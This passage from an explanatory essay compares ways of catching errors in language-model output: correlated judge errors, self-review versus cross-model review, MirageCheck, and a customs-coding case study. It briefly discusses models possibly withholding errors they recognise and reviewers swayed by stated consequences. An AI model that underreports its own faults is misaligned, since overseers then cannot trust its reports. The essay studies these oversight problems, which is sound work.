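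Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Pairs that combined a leading model with a much weaker open one had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models made many more errors and were right only about two thirds of the time.

Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause. Some of the reference verdicts may be wrong. If 4% of them are, and two good judges independently make mistakes on 4% of pairs, both judges will disagree with nearly all the wrong references. They will then seem to err together on about 3.8% of pairs, 6.5 times as often as independence predicts, even though they share no blind spot. The apparent errors of a weaker judge that is right 66% of the time would have a correlation of only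 about 0.09 with those of either good judge. These results are close to the observed pattern. Randomly changing up to 10% of the references barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but wrong references have a much larger effect on judges that make few errors of their own.

Wrong reference answers don't fully explain why models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of about 0.91 between two estimates by the same model and about 0.59 between estimates by different models. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%. On these problems,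 then, adding a different model gave some independence, but far less than one might expect.

Models' errors look even more alike in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But people face the same surprises, so surprise alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

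Models can share more misconceptions in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that some model nearly always knows the answer.

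## Which remedies fit which cause?

An honest reviewer will still miss an error if he shares the author's blind spot. If delivery is free on orders of "£50 or more", a colleague who also reads this as "more than £50" will approve a delivery charge on a £50 order, because he expects one.

A reviewer who understands the rule may still say nothing. Suppose her bonus depends on releasing the program on Friday. She sees that the charge on the £50 order is wrong, but tells herself that few customers will spend exactly £50 and that the team can fix it next week. A course on reading specifications would not help her. If the company paid her bonus regardless of the release date, she would have much less reason to keep quiet.

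| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, so that the reviewer gains only from accurate verdicts | Motivated bias | Shared blind spots and the attribution effect | Finding out which verdicts were accurate |
| Hidden authorship | Pride in one's own work and favouritism towards a name | A bonus for passing the work, a recognisable style, shared blind spots | Little money, but the reviewer loses information about the author |
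| Fresh context or a changed role label | The attribution effect, and any interest that the old conversation created | Shared blind spots, a taste for familiar wording, biases from training | One more call to the model, and sometimes the loss of instructions it needs |
| Repeated pass by the same reviewer | Slips and chance misses | Whatever caused the first miss, if it is still there | One more call or reading, and more false alarms |
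| Different model | Gaps and tastes that the two models don't share | Gaps they do share, and the interests of whoever chose the reviewer | One more call, perhaps to a dearer model, and false alarms where the reviewer knows less |
| Tool or outside evidence | Any error that the evidence exposes | Mistakes in the test or specification, and a reviewer who ignores the result | Building the tool or collecting the evidence |
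| Human specialist | Gaps that the specialist can fill | The specialist's own interests, fatigue and misconceptions | Usually the most time and money per item |

To reward accurate verdicts, an employer must first find out which verdicts were accurate, at least for a sample. Developers have the same problem when they train a model to report its faults honestly, as in the confession experiment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models checked their own solutions much more accurately after explicit training in verification. They also learned to check other models' solutions, so the training probably taught them a general skill, whether or not it removed a bias towards their own work.

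Hiding the author's name can remove useful information. For example, a reviewer who knows that a trainee did a calculation has good reason to check it more carefully. Hiding the name also doesn't address a preference for familiar wording, which rewriting the text can reduce.

Reviewing in a fresh context is about as easy as adding "Wait" or changing the role label, and like them, it helps only if the model already has the knowledge it needs. It can also cause false alarms. If a customer said early in the conversation that all prices exclude tax, a reviewer who never sees that message may report correct totals as wrong.

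### Repeated, fresh and outside reviews of the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared three of these remedies on the same 30 pieces of work, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each of the 30, 150 in total, including factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functions.

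The reviews took place under ten conditions. In four of them, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in the conversation that had produced it, in a second pass there, or in a new session with or without the original request. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed it, with or without the request. Each piece had three reviews under each condition, for a total of 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and 30 whose records looked unreliable.

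Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors that a reviewer found) with precision (the share of its findings that matched a planted error):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports eight problems, two of which match planted errors, has a precision of 25%. If the piece contains five planted errors, recall is 40% and F1 is about 31%. The average scores for reviews in a new session were:

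| Reviewer | Work only | Work and original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

Opus scored 28.6% in a new session where it saw only the work. In the original conversation, it scored 27.1% on its first pass and 21.7% on its second. Song compared every other condition with the new session, and only the second pass differed significantly, so GPT-5.4's advantage could be due to chance. Gemini Flash did no better than Opus did in the original conversation, so a weak outside reviewer had no clear advantage over self-review.

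The second pass may look worse than it was. Song's prompt told the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. But even in both passes combined, the model found only 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 in two reviews in new sessions.

Combining reviews from different models made a larger difference. One new-session review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point gap is statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

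This advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. It found 64 errors in one review, as many as Opus found in two. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that could easily be chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3).

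Of the 150 errors, Opus found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If the two models had found errors independently, they would have had about 24 in common (150 × 56/150 × 64/150), found 96 altogether and missed 54. Some errors were evidently hard for both, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics.

The outside review still added much more than a repeat review. GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Opus had missed, whereas a second review by Opus found only eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found just two more.

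The kind of work also seemed to matter. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four self-review conditions. On code, Opus in a new session had the highest score, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

### What Song's planted errors can't test

Opus planted the 150 errors itself and recorded the correct answer for each, so they could not have come from ignorance. When it later missed 94 of them, it must have failed to look closely enough, failed to recognise the fault, or decided not to report it. The experiment therefore can't show whether an outside model catches errors the author lacks the knowledge to see, which is the main reason for using one.

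The results were less encouraging for errors that models had really made. Song reanalysed the published results of ReaLMistake, a collection of right and wrong responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Adding Claude 3 Opus as an outside reviewer caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than adding a second self-review, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. When the outside reviewer helped catch more errors, more correct responses were also wrongly flagged, so Claude may only have had a lower threshold for reporting an error. All three models date from early 2024 or before, and the two self-reviews differed only in the wording of the prompt.

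The scoring is another weakness. A program matched findings to planted errors, and Song didn't check the results by hand. A finding on the right line counted as a match even if it described a different problem, and a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. The program also compared keywords with a Korean answer key, but Opus wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English. This may have made Opus's score too low, which would exaggerate the benefit of GPT-5.4.

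Song worked alone and took the self-reviews from earlier preprints, without the models' raw output. In the excluded run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it had access to. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but that doesn't rule out its having had access to the key. Opus's three new-session runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The 56.7% and 42.7% are the highest figures for each kind of pair, and the lowest are 44.7% and 30.0%.

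### Asking the same model a different question

Jin and colleagues tried to improve self-review without using another model. Their method, MirageCheck, is for the medical image questions on which models had accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia that it made from a chest X-ray and then approved.

The Contrast step produces a question that could prove the answer wrong. In a new session, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now answers "collapsed lung". The model then receives both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as whether the abnormal area is lighter or darker than the lung around it. Infected lung looks lighter on an X-ray, while the escaped air around a collapsed lung looks darker.

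In the Measure step, another new session receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and describes what the image shows. In the Bind step, the model receives this description and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came first, and chooses the answer that fits the description. If it chooses "collapsed lung", MirageCheck withdraws the approval. The second answer doesn't have to be right, because it is only used to identify what to look for.

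Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best existing method they tested, in which the model describes the image before reading the proposed answer. That figure matches their per-model results, where average false acceptance fell from 59.4% to 44.8%. Their per-dataset results instead imply a fall from 58.9% to 39.5%, or 19.4 points, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

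On one dataset, MirageCheck accepted 40.3% of wrong answers, compared with 72.5% for ordinary self-review, but it also rejected 31.4% of right answers, up from 14.8%. If the evidence follows the two bell curves, sensitivity rose from about 0.45 to 0.73, so the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Jin and colleagues instead withdrew the same number of approvals at random, the model became slightly worse at this.

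MirageCheck calls the model about nine times for each answer, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison to test whether the extra calls alone would help. A majority vote over nine ordinary self-reviews accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 55.8%. A model asked the same question nine times can make the same mistake each time, and a narrower question may avoid it.

These models could therefore detect some of the distinctions they had overlooked, so missing knowledge wasn't the whole problem. But MirageCheck still accepted about two wrong answers in five, and it was better at keeping revisions from making answers worse than at correcting errors. When models judged and revised their answers for five rounds, accuracy stayed at about 41% with MirageCheck but fell to 38.6% without it.

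### Independence and competence

A second reviewer is useful if it catches errors the first one missed without damaging too much correct work. Independence helps it catch those errors, but it also needs to be competent. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much competence matters by having two models review each other's real errors.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running them, and submitted a final version of every program. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

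| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

The difference between the two models can't by itself explain why Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's did harm. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten wrong programs, no more than Claude fixed on its own, and broke 13 that worked. It also fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, so most of those errors didn't come from a permanent gap in its knowledge, though some of the fixes may have been lucky second attempts.

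Claude's reviews may have helped mainly because Claude was the better programmer. Having GPT-5.5 write a draft and Claude review it cost $0.44 per problem and produced a correct program 90% of the time. Claude working alone cost $0.23 and was right 91% of the time, so anyone who could choose which model wrote the program would have done better to use Claude alone.

Reviewers might do less damage with different instructions. Xiang and colleagues always asked the reviewer for a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing, and this may have encouraged rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a new one that failed. The experiment covered only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that Claude models are generally better reviewers.

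*PROVE* (2026) also reports a gain, but again much of it may have come from using the strongest reviewer. On medical image questions, its method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked the answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached about 0.64 or 0.65 on theirs. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was a relatively weak reviewer and could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers, although it had not made those errors itself.

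An outside reviewer can also have gaps in its own knowledge. In Song's experiment, a keyword search, whose results nobody checked by hand, attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A model whose training data ends before a software feature is released may think a correct instruction refers to something made up. If a programmer removes the feature in response, the review has introduced an error.

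A less similar reviewer may therefore know less, as with the weak models whose errors overlapped least with those of leading models. Retraining the same model isn't a good alternative. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models.

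A team can keep the benefit of an outside reviewer by treating its findings as places to look, and changing the work only after something else has confirmed the error. A false claim that a feature doesn't exist then takes only a minute to check in the manual. But the team still has to check every false alarm, so the cross-family gains that Lu and colleagues measured are worth the time only if the reviewer is good enough at the task.

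### Outside evidence and human specialists

A test exposes an error only if its expected result is correct, and the programmer who misread the delivery rule could not have written a correct one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the tests a model writes tend to reflect its own errors. It argues for judging work against a specification from outside the model.

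The same paper cites an industrial trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of a model's suggestions when its reviews were based on specifications written by people. That suggests the developers found those reviews more useful, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors.

Without a list of correct results, a team can compare two separately written programs. Wherever their results differ, at least one is wrong. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired programs by 14 language models with one another and with older programs by people. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same test. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, but the gain depended on the problem and the programming language. Comparing programs won't reveal a misreading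 they share, because their results will still agree.

Evidence doesn't remove a reviewer's stake in the verdict either. A reviewer whose bonus is at risk may skip the £50 order or explain away its result, so someone with no bonus at risk should choose the tests and see the results. Models can also misuse evidence without having a stake. Jin's models gave wrong verdicts even though they had the coordinate that settled the question.

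A human specialist is most useful when nobody can write a reliable test in advance, for example when deciding whether an unusual contract term is enforceable. Specialists can have interests of their own, as Moore and colleagues' auditors did, and people with the same training may share a misconception. Their time is also expensive, so a company might send them mainly the cases on which two models disagree. It should also send a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, because any errors the models share will be among those.

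### Diagnosing a case

Suppose an importer uses a language model to give each product a customs code, which determines the duty. The importer has the model check each code in the same conversation and notes in its instructions that flagged products leave the warehouse late. A customs specialist rechecks 1,000 codes the model passed and finds 100 wrong.

The importer tests several remedies on these 100 errors and on 100 randomly chosen correct codes. The errors are the model's own, so they reflect any gaps in its knowledge. Planted errors would probably make changing the presentation look more useful than it is.

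| Review | Errors caught (of 100) | Right codes flagged (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same review again | 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| New session, no mention of delays | 20 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Another developer's model, same presentation | 34 | 17 | 0.5 |
| Original model, new session, with the official code definitions | 76 | 6 | 2.3 |

The repeat is necessary because the sample contains only errors the model has already missed once. On a second try it would catch a few of them by luck, in this case six. With the new presentation it catches 20, so the change itself accounts for about 14.

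That step changed both the conversation and the stated consequences. To test the two changes separately, the importer puts the sentence about delays back into the new session, and the model catches 19. The sentence therefore made little difference, and most of the improvement came from starting a new conversation. If the number had fallen back to six, the importer would have had good reason to suspect a stake in the verdict, and the remedy would have been to keep the consequences out of the instructions.

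The importer then has the other developer's model review the codes. It catches 34 errors, including 20 that the original model missed in the new session. But it also flags 17 correct codes, and its sensitivity is lower than the original's. If the original model lowered its threshold until it also flagged 17 correct codes, it would catch about 44 errors, assuming the two bell curves. The outside model may have a little knowledge that the original lacks, but overall it just flags codes more readily.

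Finally, the importer returns to the original model and adds the official definitions of the relevant codes. It now catches 76 errors, including 18 of the 20 it caught without them. To check whether the improvement is luck, the importer can use McNemar's test, which Xiang and colleagues used to compare their reviews. The test counts only the errors that one review caught and the other missed. The model caught 58 errors only with the definitions and two only without them. If the definitions made no difference, each of these 60 errors would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split of 58 to two would practically never happen.

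Most of the missed errors therefore came from information the model lacked or couldn't recall, so the importer should review codes in a new session with the definitions. For every 1,000 codes that the old review passed, the new review would flag 76 wrong codes and about 54 right ones, which the specialist could check in just under 11 hours at five minutes each. The outside model would flag 34 wrong codes and about 153 right ones. Checking those would take nearly 16 hours and find fewer than half as many errors.

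The importer should choose differently if the results are different. If the new session had caught 70 errors without the definitions, collecting them might not have been worth the trouble. If the outside model had caught 70 errors and wrongly flagged only five correct codes, it would have been the better reviewer, whether because it had different knowledge or more skill.

The specialist should look at the 24 errors that remain. Suppose 15 of them involve shoes whose duty depends on whether the upper is leather or cloth, and the product descriptions don't mention the material. No reviewer could work that out, so the importer has to ask the suppliers. The other nine may need the specialist's judgment. The importer picked the best of several remedies on a single sample, so the 76% may be partly luck. A new sample of errors would give a fairer estimate.
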